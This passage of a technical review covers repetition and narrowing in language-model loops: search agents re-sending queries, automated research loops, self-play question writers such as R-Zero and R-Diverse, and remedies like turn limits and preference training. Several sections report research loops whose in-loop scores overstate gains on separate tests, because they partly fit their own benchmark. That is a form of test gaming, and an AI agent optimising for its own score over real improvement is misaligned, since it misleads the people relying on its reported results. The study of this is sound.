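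Hiding the details of a search from the first copy can also make it repeat its requests. In one case, the second copy couldn't open a page on the World Bank's website and didn't report it, so the first copy kept sending requests that ran into the same problem. Agents in *DeLoop* similarly repeated calls that had disappeared from their context.

Telling the models not to send equivalent queries made little difference. In a test on the book questions, the Qwen model's rate fell from 19.4% to 17.7%, while GPT-5's rose from 4.4% to 6.6%.

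The three studies of repeated queries give very different rates, partly because they use different rules.

| Source | What counts as a repeat | Share of consecutive queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Same or nearly the same query, according to a judge model | 32.2% |
| Stojanovska and colleagues | Same search for the same item, according to a judge model | 9% |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | Jaccard similarity of at least 0.85 | 0.0–5.0% |

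The repeats that Ning and colleagues found had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.82, so many would probably fail the test that Liu, Zhu and colleagues used. The studies also used different agents and questions, which makes it impossible to say how much of the gap between their results comes from the test.

### Research loops that return to the same ideas

An automated research loop gets a clearer signal than a search agent because every proposal gets a score. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent ran about 100 experiments over ten weeks to improve the design of an image-recognition model. The agent kept each change that beat the best result so far and undid the rest.

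One early idea produced about 80% of the total gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The agent then ran dozens of experiments with little improvement. Progress resumed after it gained access to research papers, which suggests that outside information helped. However, its instructions were revised at the same time to allow larger changes to the code, and the two causes can't be separated with only one run.

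Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the agent's preference for small changes mainly to the rule for keeping them. If a bold redesign needs two more adjustments before it improves results, it will lose its first comparison and the agent will discard it. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) likewise warns that research loops without outside direction tend to settle on small refinements of their current best version.

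*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this narrowing over many more steps. In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed edits to a program, the edited program ran for up to five minutes, and the loop kept edits that improved a test score. There were four tasks, each run at least three times: training a small language model from scratch, teaching a model to follow instructions, improving a model's mathematical reasoning, and writing better prompts for a fixed model.

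To measure how varied the ideas were, they converted a one-sentence description of each edit's purpose into an embedding. A clustering program then grouped descriptions whose embeddings were close together, with at least five in each group, and they counted the groups that had recently gained a new member. They also measured surface variety as the average edit distance between the 20 most recently accepted edits.

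Over 500 steps, the surface variety hardly changed, but the number of active groups fell by 50% to 70%. Accepted edits also became less varied when sorted into nine fixed categories. On the instruction task, the entropy across these categories fell from 1.76 at step 30 to 1.18 at step 300. In the terms used earlier for topics, that is a fall from 5.8 to 3.3 effective categories. People's labels for a sample of edits showed a similar decline.

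In one run that trained a small language model, the agent's edits in the first 60 steps included changes to the model's structure, its data and its safeguards against overfitting. By step 200, 74% of accepted edits on this task adjusted the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) or related settings. At step 257, the agent lengthened the warm-up period from 200 to 240 training steps. At step 289, it shortened the period to 220, undoing half of the earlier change, although neither edit repeated the text of a previous one.

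By step 300, the scores inside the loop also overstated the improvement on separate tests by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6. In the mathematics task, accuracy rose by 11.7 percentage points, from 31.2% to 42.9%, on the problems that guided the loop, but by only 4.5 and 4.4 points on two tests the loop didn't use.

He and colleagues explain the narrowing with three effects. The model proposes familiar kinds of edit more often than unusual ones. Small adjustments are more likely to produce a reliable gain, so the loop accepts them more often. The model then sees these successes in its history and proposes more of the same. If π(c) is the share of proposals in category c and α(c) is the chance that the loop accepts such an edit, then

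share of c among accepted edits = π(c) × α(c) / (sum of π × α over all categories)

Suppose 60% of proposals are small adjustments and 40% are redesigns, and the loop accepts 30% of the adjustments and 10% of the redesigns. Adjustments then make up 82% of accepted edits. If each new round of proposals has the same mix as the last round's accepted edits, adjustments make up 93% of accepted edits in the second round and 98% in the third. A real model wouldn't copy its history so exactly, and He and colleagues didn't test the three effects separately. But the example shows that a modest preference can grow until nearly all accepted edits are of one kind, even though every score is real.

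The pattern appeared with two other models writing the proposals and with another code-editing program. In a single run of 1,000 steps, it grew worse. It also appeared in a small test outside machine learning, where the agent had to make a data-processing program run faster. The number of groups fell from 11 to 5 in 150 steps. (Sampling proposals for variety and checking them against separate tests reduced both the narrowing and the inflated gains.)

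A plain question chain doesn't accept or reject its questions, so only the first and third effects apply to it. If a program scored the questions and kept the best ones, the second effect would apply too.

### Ideas, one after another and in groups

Search agents and automated research loops can be compared with loops that generate ideas without outside results. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) had GPT-4o propose ten fitness products, one at a time, with its earlier ideas in the context. This closely resembles a short chain that keeps its history, except that the model was asked for products instead of questions. They ran 99 of these sessions and asked 99 people for ten ideas each.

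For their main measure, Deng and colleagues had a model assign each idea three categories: its area of fitness, the need it served and the type of product. There were 28 categories in all. They avoided embeddings for this measure because embeddings are too sensitive to wording. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a cosine similarity of 0.71, while two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored 0.37.

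Each further idea added about 1.02 new categories, both for the model and for people. Deng and colleagues compare this with a maximum of 3, which is a demanding standard because even random ideas would add only about 1.75 if every category were equally likely, since some categories would repeat. The model got stuck on its early ideas, but no more than people did.

Ideas from separate sessions were much more alike than ideas from separate people. The first ideas from ten sessions covered an average of 8.7 categories, compared with 14.3 for ten people. With a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the average was only 4.2. Starting a new chain may therefore bring back the same opening ideas, as also seemed to happen in the runs by single copies of a model.

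Having several agents discuss an idea doesn't necessarily reduce repetition. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, collected more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. In each session, a group of agents, mostly copies of DeepSeek-V3, talked and then wrote one proposal. Across sessions, proposals were more varied when the agents were told to act as early-career researchers of equal rank (Vendi Score 8.08) than when they acted as experts from different fields (4.65). A judge model rated the experts' proposals slightly higher, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88.

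Chen and colleagues also report that larger groups use their agents less efficiently. The Vendi Score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven. Multiplying these by the number of agents gives total scores of about 3.1 and 3.3, so the larger groups' proposals were only slightly more varied. Each session produces one proposal regardless of group size, so there is little reason to expect variety across sessions to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

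Within a single session, ideas became more varied from round to round, even as the group's general direction settled. The researchers saw the lack of variety only when they compared proposals from many sessions, so a designer who read one transcript could easily miss it.

### Checking, convergence and waste

Repetition can be useful. An agent may search twice to confirm a fact, and a research loop may concentrate on one kind of edit because it works best. Telling these cases from waste requires information besides the prompts.

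A second search can confirm a fact only if it finds another source. Repeated queries in the DeepResearchGym logs shared 78% of their results, so most of them could have confirmed very little. Rereading the same pages might still correct a misreading, but an agent that has kept them in its context can do that without another search.

Known answers also help identify repeated requests that were unnecessary in hindsight. In Stojanovska and colleagues' experiments, the first copy of the model sent an item out again after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about facts too recent for its training. But the model had no confirmation that these answers were correct, and checking more often makes sense when it can't rely on what it learned in training.

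The right amount of variety in ideas depends on the task. Chen and colleagues found less variety in proposals about physics and policy than in those about AI research, and argue that this is appropriate where facts or established agreement limit the range of good answers. Pushing for more variety in those fields might produce false ideas. Similarly, a chain of questions about a settled fact should run out of good questions sooner than one about a possible invention.

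Research loops allow the firmest test because researchers can check whether an improvement carries over to other data. He et al. first made sure that their separate tests could detect a real improvement. When they applied 12 edits already known to work, an average of 93% of the gain carried over, compared with 11% for eight edits designed only to raise the loop's own score. In the ordinary loops, 38% to 49% of the gain carried over, and the gap between gains on the loop's own test and on the separate tests widened as the runs went on. The loops were therefore partly fitting their own test, not simply converging on the best methods. This doesn't prove that narrowing caused the poor results, since both developed together.

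In another control, the program chose edits at random from 200 that the model had written at the start. In the mathematics task, these edits raised the loop's own score by 5.6 points, less than half as much as the ordinary loop did. Of those 5.6 points, 4.1 (74%) carried over, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary loop. On all four tasks, random edits achieved between 81% and 98% of the ordinary loop's outside gain. Most of what the model added by reading its results and choosing the next edit therefore raised only the loop's own score and did not carry over.

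## Repetition among questions that models write to train themselves

Some researchers train a model on questions it has written, whereas the loops described so far leave the model unchanged. They start with two copies of one model. One copy, the question writer, writes problems, and the other, the solver, tries to answer them. Reinforcement learning then trains the writer to produce more of the kinds of question that earned a high reward, and the solver to give more of the answers that counted as correct. The next round starts with the updated models.

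A model that writes its own training questions usually gets the same instruction every time and doesn't see its earlier questions, so the questions don't form a chain in the ordinary sense. Repetition carries over through training instead. If one type of question earns a high reward, later versions of the model will produce more of it, even with no earlier questions in their context to copy.

### An early filter for repeated instructions

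The best-known early method for limiting repetition compared the wording of instructions. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write instructions and then trained GPT-3 on them. The list began with 175 tasks written by people. At each step, the model was shown eight instructions from the list, six written by people and two by the model, and wrote new ones. The program kept a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already on the list was below 0.7. The final list had 52,445 instructions.

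Like other tests based on shared words, this filter can keep reworded duplicates and reject new questions. It can also be wasteful. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) reports that the filter discards about half of all generated instructions at a threshold of 0.7 and roughly 20% at 0.85.

But the filter compares each new instruction with the whole list. GPT-3 wasn't retrained while it wrote the list, so a duplicate that got through couldn't change the model, although it might later appear among the examples in its prompts. *SeRL* (2025) applies the same filter in a loop that trains the model repeatedly, so a missed duplicate can matter more.

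### R-Zero's reward and penalty

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a closed loop that starts without any example questions. The writer produces mathematics problems, and the solver answers each one ten times. Since the program has no answer key, it treats the most common answer as correct. If p is the share of answers that match it, the question earns

1 − 2|p − ½|

The formula gives 1 when half the answers match and 0 when they all do. It is meant to reward questions that the solver gets right about half the time, but it measures agreement rather than correctness. When the researchers checked the most common answers against GPT-4o's, 79% were correct in the first round and 63% in the third.

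With this reward alone, the writer could find one good question and repeat it. R-Zero therefore calculates the BLEU score for pairs of questions in a batch and groups questions into a cluster when 1 − BLEU is below 0.5. Each question then loses |C|/|B|, where |C| is the number of questions in its cluster and |B| is the number in the batch. The full reward is

max(0, 1 − 2|p − ½| − |C|/|B|)

The table shows four questions from an invented batch of eight. The other four have nothing in common with these or with one another.

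| Question | p | Reward before penalty | Penalty | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A farm has chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs. How many rabbits are there? | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 0.625 |
| The same, with 20 heads and 56 legs | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 0.425 |
| The same, with 50 heads and 140 legs | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 0 |
| Of the 35 vehicles outside a hotel, some are cars and the rest are motorcycles. If they have 94 wheels in total, how many are cars? | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.875 |

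The three farm questions have BLEU scores of about 0.7 with one another, so they form a cluster. The vehicle question shares no three-word sequence with them, so it counts as unique and gets the highest reward. But it is the same problem as the first farm question, with cars in place of rabbits and motorcycles in place of chickens, and the answer is still 12. Training favours questions whose reward is above their group's average, so a model rewarded this way would learn to reuse the same problem with a different story.

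The penalty is also weak when a batch is large. Three near-duplicates among 128 questions would lose only 0.023 each.

The penalty still raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, from 45.76 to 49.07 on seven mathematics benchmarks. But the average didn't keep rising with more rounds of training, and it fell to 46.52 in the fourth. Smaller models peaked sooner. The falling accuracy of the solver's most common answers could explain part of this decline, so repetition isn't necessarily the only cause.

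### Why the penalty can fall while repetition rises

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tracked repetition in R-Zero over several rounds. Repetition increased both within rounds and relative to earlier rounds, according to two separate measures. The repetition penalty fell over the same period, which suggests growing variety. GPT-4o, used as a judge, classified 71% of new questions as duplicates of earlier ones at first and 84% later.

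Those percentages depend heavily on the judge's instructions, which were to choose "duplicate" when in doubt and to count two problems as duplicates if they needed the same technique. Two quite different questions that both use the quadratic formula would count as duplicates. The stock of earlier questions also grows every round, so a close match becomes easier to find even if the model writing the questions doesn't change. That growth can't explain the rise in repetition within rounds, however.

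Li and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the penalty. First, it compares a question only with others in the same batch, so the writer can repeat an old question in a later batch without being penalized. Second, it compares wording, so it can miss an old problem retold with a new story, as in the vehicle question above. Their own example pairs a puzzle about chickens and rabbits with one about cars and wheels.

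Another of their examples is less convincing as a case of hidden rewording. Three questions from different rounds all ask how many ways the letters of "MATHEMATICS" can be arranged with no two vowels adjacent. Li and colleagues describe their BLEU scores as relatively low, but with punctuation removed the scores are between 0.54 and 0.69. R-Zero would therefore have put all three in one cluster if they had appeared in the same batch. The penalty missed the repetition because it didn't compare new questions with those from earlier rounds.

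### Remembering old questions and comparing solutions

R-Diverse changes both what the program compares and how far back it looks. For each new question, it takes these steps:

1. A coding model writes a short Python function that would solve the question. It turns the numbers into inputs and replaces names such as "rabbits" with letters.
2. Another model converts this function into an embedding.
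3. The program compares the embedding with those of questions stored from earlier rounds. It records the highest cosine similarity and the average.
4. It subtracts a penalty from the question's reward if either number is too high.
5. At the end of the round, it stores the new questions of suitable difficulty, for which the most common answer made up about 30% to 80% of the solver's answers.

The penalty in the fourth step is

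0.5 × max(0, highest − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, average − 0.25)

If a question's highest similarity to an old question is 0.9 and its average similarity to old questions is 0.45, it loses 0.2 for the highest similarity and 0.1 for the average, or 0.3 in total. A question with the same average but a highest similarity of only 0.5 would still lose 0.1. The penalty on the average therefore discourages questions that resemble many old ones without copying any single one.

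Comparing solutions shows that the vehicle question repeats the one about chickens and rabbits, because the function for each would contain the equations x + y = n1 and 2x + 4y = n2. R-Diverse also uses these embeddings instead of BLEU to find duplicates within a batch. It takes 30% of the solver's training questions from memory so that the solver doesn't forget older material.

The highest-similarity check is close to the third reading in the detector described earlier and would suit an ordinary question chain. Comparing solutions would be harder to apply there. Some questions, such as why salt mattered in history, have no natural solution program. For a practical question, such as the one about pickling, changing the temperature could change the answer without changing the program. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work in areas that are hard to express formally.

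### How much the changes help

The main results are averages over the same seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Rounds | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 42.58 | 49.18 |
| R-Zero | 3 | 49.07 | 54.69 |
| R-Diverse | 3 | 50.68 | 55.40 |
| R-Diverse | 5 | 52.59 | 56.46 |

For the smaller model, R-Diverse's lead of 3.52 points comes from comparing five rounds of R-Diverse with three of R-Zero. After three rounds each, the lead is 1.61 points, and for the larger model it is only 0.71. But extra rounds wouldn't have helped R-Zero, because in Li and colleagues' tests the smaller model's average under R-Zero fell to 42.9 by the fifth round, almost back to its untrained level. R-Diverse's main advantage is therefore that training can continue longer without doing harm.

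The exact size of R-Diverse's lead is uncertain because Huang, Yu and colleagues give R-Zero's average for the smaller model as 49.07 in one place and 49.93 in another. The difference comes entirely from two competition exams, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. With the higher figure, R-Diverse would lead by 0.75 points after three rounds.

AIME 2025 also makes R-Diverse's progress look steadier than it was. The smaller model's score on this exam ranged from 2.19 to 16.04 across the five rounds, enough to move the seven-benchmark average by about two points. Without the exam, R-Diverse would still improve on R-Zero, but the average would no longer rise in every round. It would dip from 58.1 to 57.6 in the fourth round before reaching 59.5 in the fifth.

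Li and colleagues also removed parts of R-Diverse to see how much each contributed to the smaller model's score.

| Part removed | Average | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.59 | – |
| All use of memory | 49.62 | 2.97 |
| Both memory penalties | 49.88 | 2.71 |
| Highest-similarity penalty only | 50.60 | 1.99 |
| Average-similarity penalty only | 50.64 | 1.95 |
| Old questions in the solver's training | 51.18 | 1.41 |
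| Comparison of solution programs | 50.50 | 2.09 |

Memory appears to matter most. The effects of the two similarity penalties partly overlap, since removing both lowers the score by less than the two separate drops combined. Including old questions in the solver's training helps mainly when the penalties are active. Removing those questions lowers the score by 1.41 points with the penalties in place but only 0.26 without them. This is consistent with the solver having to train on old questions again when the writer keeps moving to new material. But these scores come without margins of error, and one exam can shift the average by two points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

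### Writing questions one at a time

A model can also write all its training questions before training begins. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) compared this with writing one question at each training step. The model that wrote the questions had 3 billion parameters and received only a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic. A question earned a reward of 1 if some, but not all, of the solver's answers matched, and 0 otherwise. Repetition carried no separate penalty.

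For the comparison, the model was instructed to cover a wide range of difficulty and wrote 6,400 arithmetic questions in advance, 16 at a time. These were noticeably less varied than the questions written one at a time during training, and the solver learned less from them. Over 20 training steps, the questions written during training went from sums such as 563 + 247 − 189 to expressions with brackets, division and powers.

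The experiment doesn't show that writing questions one at a time caused the difference, because the model that did so was also trained during the experiment, while the model that wrote its questions in advance was not. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues think the difference arose because a reward that responds to the solver's ability guides a model better than a request for "diverse" questions. The evidence for greater variety is a plot of the questions rather than a score, and it covers only arithmetic.

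Training a model to write questions can also narrow what it writes. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, studied Absolute Zero, a loop in which one model writes and solves coding problems and a program checks the answers. As training went on, the model concentrated its probability on fewer next tokens. This narrowing was slower when they didn't train the model on its question writing. They suggest that training both roles puts twice as much pressure on the model to narrow. A narrower choice of tokens makes varied questions less likely, though it doesn't necessarily mean fewer kinds of question. Replacing the loop's usual reward with one that peaks at a 50% solve rate, as in R-Zero, didn't slow the narrowing and slightly reduced accuracy.

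### Later attempts to keep questions varied

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that R-Zero's writer narrows early, with nearly all of the narrowing happening between the first and second rounds. By then, most questions were too easy. The solver's average success rate had risen to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.92 for the 8-billion-parameter one, although the reward is highest at 0.5. A BLEU-based measure of repetition and the share of questions whose embeddings were far from all earlier ones both stayed flat throughout, so neither measure revealed the narrowing.

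One remedy blocks a random 15% or 25% of the question-writing model's vocabulary and changes the blocked tokens with every batch, so the model can't settle on one fixed wording. Blocking 25% raised the larger model's average on six mathematics benchmarks after five rounds from 39.4 to 43.8, but lowered the smaller model's from 38.3 to 36.5. Blocking 15% raised the smaller model's average slightly, to 39.3.

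Blocking words could create variety by producing nonsense, and the writer's own answers did become about 7% less accurate. To test this, Dineen and colleagues kept only questions whose answers another model had confirmed and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on them. It averaged 41.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 38.2 for a model trained on confirmed questions from the ordinary loop, so at least some of the added variety was useful.

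Several later loops use R-Zero's penalty or something close to it. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to open-ended questions, which are closer to those in an ordinary chain. The model that writes each question also writes a hint, and its reward is higher when the hint lowers the probability that the other model assigns to its own unaided answer. G-Zero then subtracts the same BLEU-based penalty, |C|/|B|, so like R-Zero it misses repeats of questions from earlier batches.

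*Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps the penalty unchanged. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) selects among sets of questions instead of training the question writer, but it also measures repetition with BLEU. It multiplies the penalty by 10, so even a question of ideal difficulty gets no reward once a tenth of the set resembles it. In R-Zero, the whole batch would have to resemble it. A heavier penalty discourages near-copies more strongly, but it doesn't make BLEU better at detecting the same problem in a different story.

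Current models also produce a narrow range of questions before any of this training begins. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models each write 1,000 requests without examples. The most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, had a Vendi Score (a measure of variety) of 12.0, and GPT-5.5's scored 11.1. The 175 human-written tasks from Self-Instruct scored 20.0. Using this whole collection to prompt the writing model raised the score for 1,000 new requests to 29.1. Other ways of using the human tasks helped less, so variety depends on how the program uses its examples as well as on whether it has any. The experiment tested only how models write requests, so it doesn't show whether the extra variety would last through several rounds of training.

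## What limits repetition and drift, and what does not

R-Diverse reduced repetition by penalizing it during training. People who run an ordinary question chain usually can't retrain the model, but they can decide when the chain stops, what text the model sees and which questions to pass on. Researchers have tested remedies at each of these points, but mostly on tool-using agents, research loops and open conversations, so it is an inference that they would also work in a question chain.

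### Limits on the number of rounds

A turn limit stops a program after a fixed number of steps. Most toolkits for building agents include one, such as max_iterations in LangChain and max_turns in OpenAI's Agents SDK. The limit works only if it covers the loop that repeats, and developers sometimes leave it out, set it to a value that has no effect, or attach it to the wrong loop.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that can keep making costly calls with no guarantee of stopping. Their program flagged 74 loops, and they confirmed 68 by hand. These were in 47 projects, or about 0.7% of the total, but the true share may be higher because the search could have missed some loops.

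One of the 68 was in a project called Bisheng. Its code calls a model repeatedly, adding text to the history on each pass, until the model's output no longer requests a web search. The main loop has no other exit, because the nearby "break" command leaves only a smaller loop inside it. A question chain that runs until the model generates no more questions has the same weakness, and the bug-fixing loops described earlier suggest that a model may rarely indicate that nothing is left to do.

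A turn limit also doesn't improve the quality of a chain. A chain limited to 50 rounds can still contain the same question 50 times. Hou and colleagues exclude loops that merely make no progress, because these can't be identified from code alone. Doubling the rounds of a chain that keeps its full history roughly quadruples the text processed, so a separate limit on tokens is worth having.

The program can also stop when the chain stalls. According to *DeLoop*, the agent platform OpenHands flags an agent as stuck when the same action produces the same result four times in a row. That rule would never detect a chain that alternates between two questions.

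### Refusing repeats and training against them

A program can block a repeated call and let the run continue. *DeLoop* tested this with Qwen3-8B on the CodeGym tasks, with the agent's older history summarized. When the agent proposed a call it had already made, the program returned the earlier result with a warning instead of running the call again. The paper's own remedy is to train the model on its past repeats.

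| Remedy | Tasks with a repeat proposed | Repeats proposed per task | Tasks in which a repeat ran | Steps per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 5.29 | 57.3% | 15.00 | 25.1% |
| Refusing repeats | 71.3% | 4.77 | 5.7% | 14.71 | 25.3% |
| Training on repeats | 13.6% | 0.38 | 6.1% | 4.67 | 25.9% |
| Both | 13.7% | 0.25 | 1.3% | 4.84 | 27.7% |

The two rows with refusals come from single runs. Without a remedy, the first column is higher than the third because some repeated calls returned new results, and the paper doesn't count those calls as loops.

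Refusal stopped most repeats from running, but the agent kept proposing them. It wrote out every refused call in full, so it used about as many tokens as before (24,900 per task, compared with 23,900). Refusal should save more tokens in a question chain, where the answer is usually much longer than the question. But the program then has to get a different question. At temperature 0, the same request will probably produce the same question, so the second request has to mention the rejected question or use a different setting.

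The training method takes its examples from the agent's own runs:

1. The program finds a call that repeats an earlier one and gets the same result.
2. It looks further along the same run for the first different call that isn't a repeat.
3. It pairs the two calls with the history that came before the repeat. If the agent never escapes the loop, there is no pair.
4. Training teaches the model to prefer the second call in that situation.

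For the agent that kept searching for the same server, the preferred call was its own later step of marking the server as visited. Nobody has to label anything, and the run doesn't have to succeed. Qwen3-8B trained on 8,000 such pairs with a method called direct preference optimization, which minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × (change for the preferred call − change for the repeat))

Each "change" is the call's log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the original. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β was 0.05. Over training, the preferred call's average log-probability fell from −44.0 to −51.1, and the repeat's fell from −40.6 to −132.6. The changes are −7.1 and −92.0, so the bracket is 84.9, and multiplying by β gives about 4.25. The loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.01 because the repeat became far less likely, even though the preferred call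 also became slightly less likely.

Both halves of each training pair matter. Training only on the preferred calls left repeats in 37.7% of tasks, and replacing each preferred call with a random earlier action left them in 41.9%. Training on pairs of random actions from the same run, for as long as in the main method, didn't help at all.

A model can also repeat itself less by doing less. *DeLoop* states that if every action after the history has been summarized has at least a probability δ of being a repeat, and the model averages at most ε repeats per task, then it can take at most ε/δ such actions per task on average. With δ at 10% and ε at 0.5, that is five actions. The trained agent became much briefer, but this doesn't explain the whole improvement. Between steps 5 and 9, repeats made up 4.1% of its actions, compared with 22.3% for the untrained agent. The advantage was smaller by steps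 15 to 19, when the figures were 25.7% and 42.8%, which is discouraging for chains of hundreds of rounds.

Reducing repeats hardly raised the share of tasks that Qwen3-8B solved. The two larger Qwen models gained about seven percentage points each, recovering most of what they had lost to summarizing. A version trained on a wider mix of tasks cut repeats on a web research benchmark from 22.4% of runs to 1.2% without changing accuracy, but it solved slightly fewer tasks than before on two other benchmarks. Near-duplicate calls also fell under the main method, from 34.3% of actions to 19.0%, but they remained much more common than exact repeats and would be the main problem in a question chain.

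### Temperature, prompts and other settings

Training of this kind targets one narrow fault, whereas Kong and colleagues tried to widen the whole range of meaning in conversations between models. They tried thirteen kinds of change and tested most of them against the standard set-up over 200 rounds, with three runs for each model.

| Change | Versions tested |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 2 |
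| Maximum message length | 200 and 1,500 tokens |
| Prompt | Six alternatives |
| Long-term memory | Switched off |
| Choice of memories to show the model | One method favouring variety |
| Penalty on words that lead back to recent messages | One |
| Number of copies | 1, 3, 5 and 10 |
| Mixture of different models | One group of three |
| Models retrained to refuse less | Two |
| Reduced tendency to agree | One strength |
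| Training for diversity | One reward |
| Software that organizes the conversation | Two alternatives |
| Random disturbances from outside | One, every 30 rounds |

None of these ideas reliably produced broader conversations that still made sense. However, most got only one or two attempts, and Kong and colleagues say that other versions might work. Their main measures, distance from the first ten rounds and distance between runs, measure variety imperfectly, and three runs per model could be too few to detect a modest improvement.

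As temperature rose from 0 to 2, Phi-4's vocabulary grew about 36-fold, but its average distance from the first ten rounds fell from 0.15 to 0.02 and the distance between its runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. GPT-4-mini's vocabulary grew 21-fold, while the same two distances fell from 0.11 to 0.03 and from 0.27 to 0.04.

At a temperature of 2, though, much of the text was nonsense. By the second round, Phi-4 was writing strings such as "Copy Client Purdue result Yorkers". Such text has no subject to move away from, and its embeddings may all be similar, so the low distances probably reflect lost coherence more than a narrow choice of subjects. Within runs, movement was generally greatest at intermediate temperatures. The result is therefore a reason to avoid extreme settings, but it doesn't show that every increase in temperature narrows a conversation.

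Some of the prompts were forceful requests for variety. One included the line "MEMORY is a blacklist, not a seed" and required each message to differ from earlier ones in at least three respects, such as subject, setting and format. Another had the model list 8 to 15 things to avoid, think of three new topics and choose the one furthest from the list. A third gave the three copies different jobs, with one proposing ideas, one criticizing them and one preserving neglected ideas. Some of these prompts helped some models, but none helped consistently. All of them relied on the model to notice and correct its own repetition, and nothing happened if it failed to do so.

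The program chose memories more mechanically. It removed stored messages that nearly duplicated others, drew on both older and recent rounds, and temporarily left out any memory that had appeared twice in a row. This made the text that the models read more varied, but the program still accepted whatever they wrote.

Training for diversity acted on the writing directly. Qwen-7B produced six possible continuations at a time, and each received the reward

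0.7 × log(1 − r + ε) + 0.3 × log(1 − a + ε)

where r is its similarity to recent messages (including those of the other copies), a is its similarity to the first three rounds, and ε is a tiny number that prevents log(0). If both similarities fall from 0.9 to 0.5, the reward rises from about −2.3 to −0.7. Nothing in this formula requires the text to make sense. A separate penalty for straying from the original model was meant to preserve ordinary language, but it evidently wasn't strong enough.

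The trained model's average distance from the first ten rounds rose by 0.403. Its average distance from rounds 11 to 20 rose by only 0.094, which was not statistically significant, so the model moved away early and then changed little. Separate runs moved further apart because each had settled into different nonsense. A question chain that rewards only distance from old questions could fail in the same way.

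### Choosing among proposals

A program can also ask for several proposals and pick one. He and colleagues did this in the automated research loops described earlier, where a model edits a program and the loop keeps edits that raise a test score. Their method has three parts:

1. **Favour neglected categories.** The model proposes several edits, and the program sorts them into nine categories, such as changes to the data or to the learning rate. It gives each proposal a weight of 1/p, where p is the share of the last 20 accepted edits that belong to the same category.
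2. **Reject ideas too close to remembered ones.** The program compares each proposal's one-sentence description with those of the last 200 accepted edits. It drops the proposal if any cosine similarity exceeds 0.85, then draws one of the remaining proposals at random, in proportion to their weights.
3. **Go back when an outside check disagrees.** Every ten steps, the program tests its best version on separate data that the model never sees. If the gain on the loop's own test exceeds the outside gain by too much, the program returns to the last version that passed and tells the model that it has done so, without revealing the scores.

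Suppose 12 of the last 20 accepted edits changed the learning rate and one changed the data. A learning-rate proposal then has a weight of 1.67 and a data proposal a weight of 20. If the model generates nine learning-rate edits and one data edit, the data edit has a 57% chance of being selected instead of 10%. This counteracts the feedback that narrowed the ordinary loops.

The next table compares the full method with other remedies and with versions that lack one or two parts. The first number is the drop in the number of active groups of similar ideas from a fifth of the way through the run to its end. The second is the share of the loop's own gain that also appeared on the outside tests.

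| Version | Loss of idea groups | Gain that carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 68% | 44% |
| Higher temperature | 61% | 46% |
| Written reflection before each step | 59% | 48% |
| R-Diverse's memory penalty | 39% | 56% |
| Reward for covering more groups | 34% | 59% |
| Outside check, keeping the best version | 66% | 62% |
| Neglected categories only | 46% | 58% |
| Memory only | 39% | 61% |
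| Outside check with returns only | 55% | 67% |
| Categories and memory | 28% | 71% |
| Categories and outside check | 42% | 74% |
| Memory and outside check | 31% | 75% |
| All three parts | 21% | 79% |

The full method cut the loss of idea groups from 68% to 21%, a relative reduction of 69.1%, while keeping 98% of the ordinary loop's gain on its own test. Removing the memory reduced variety the most, and removing the outside check most reduced the share of the gain that carried over. The parts' effects overlap, since their separate contributions add up to far more than their combined contribution.

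About 78% of the gain from the random edits described earlier carried over, nearly the same share as for the full method, but the gain was only half as large. In the mathematics task, the full method's outside gain works out to about 8.5 percentage points, roughly twice that of the ordinary loop or the random edits.

The higher-temperature comparison may not have tested the effect of temperature, because these runs used Claude Opus 4.7, which, according to OpenRouter, ignores that setting. The small differences from the ordinary loop are consistent with the setting having had no effect.

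The drop in lost idea groups is partly built into the method, because the program rejects edits whose descriptions have similar embeddings, and He and colleagues use the same kind of embedding to count the groups. The gains on outside tests are better evidence because they don't depend on embeddings. The third part of the method uses one set of these tests, so He and colleagues also measured gains on a second set that no part of the loop used. 74% of the gain carried over to the second set, compared with 41% for the ordinary loop. The improvement also appeared with two other models and another code-editing program.

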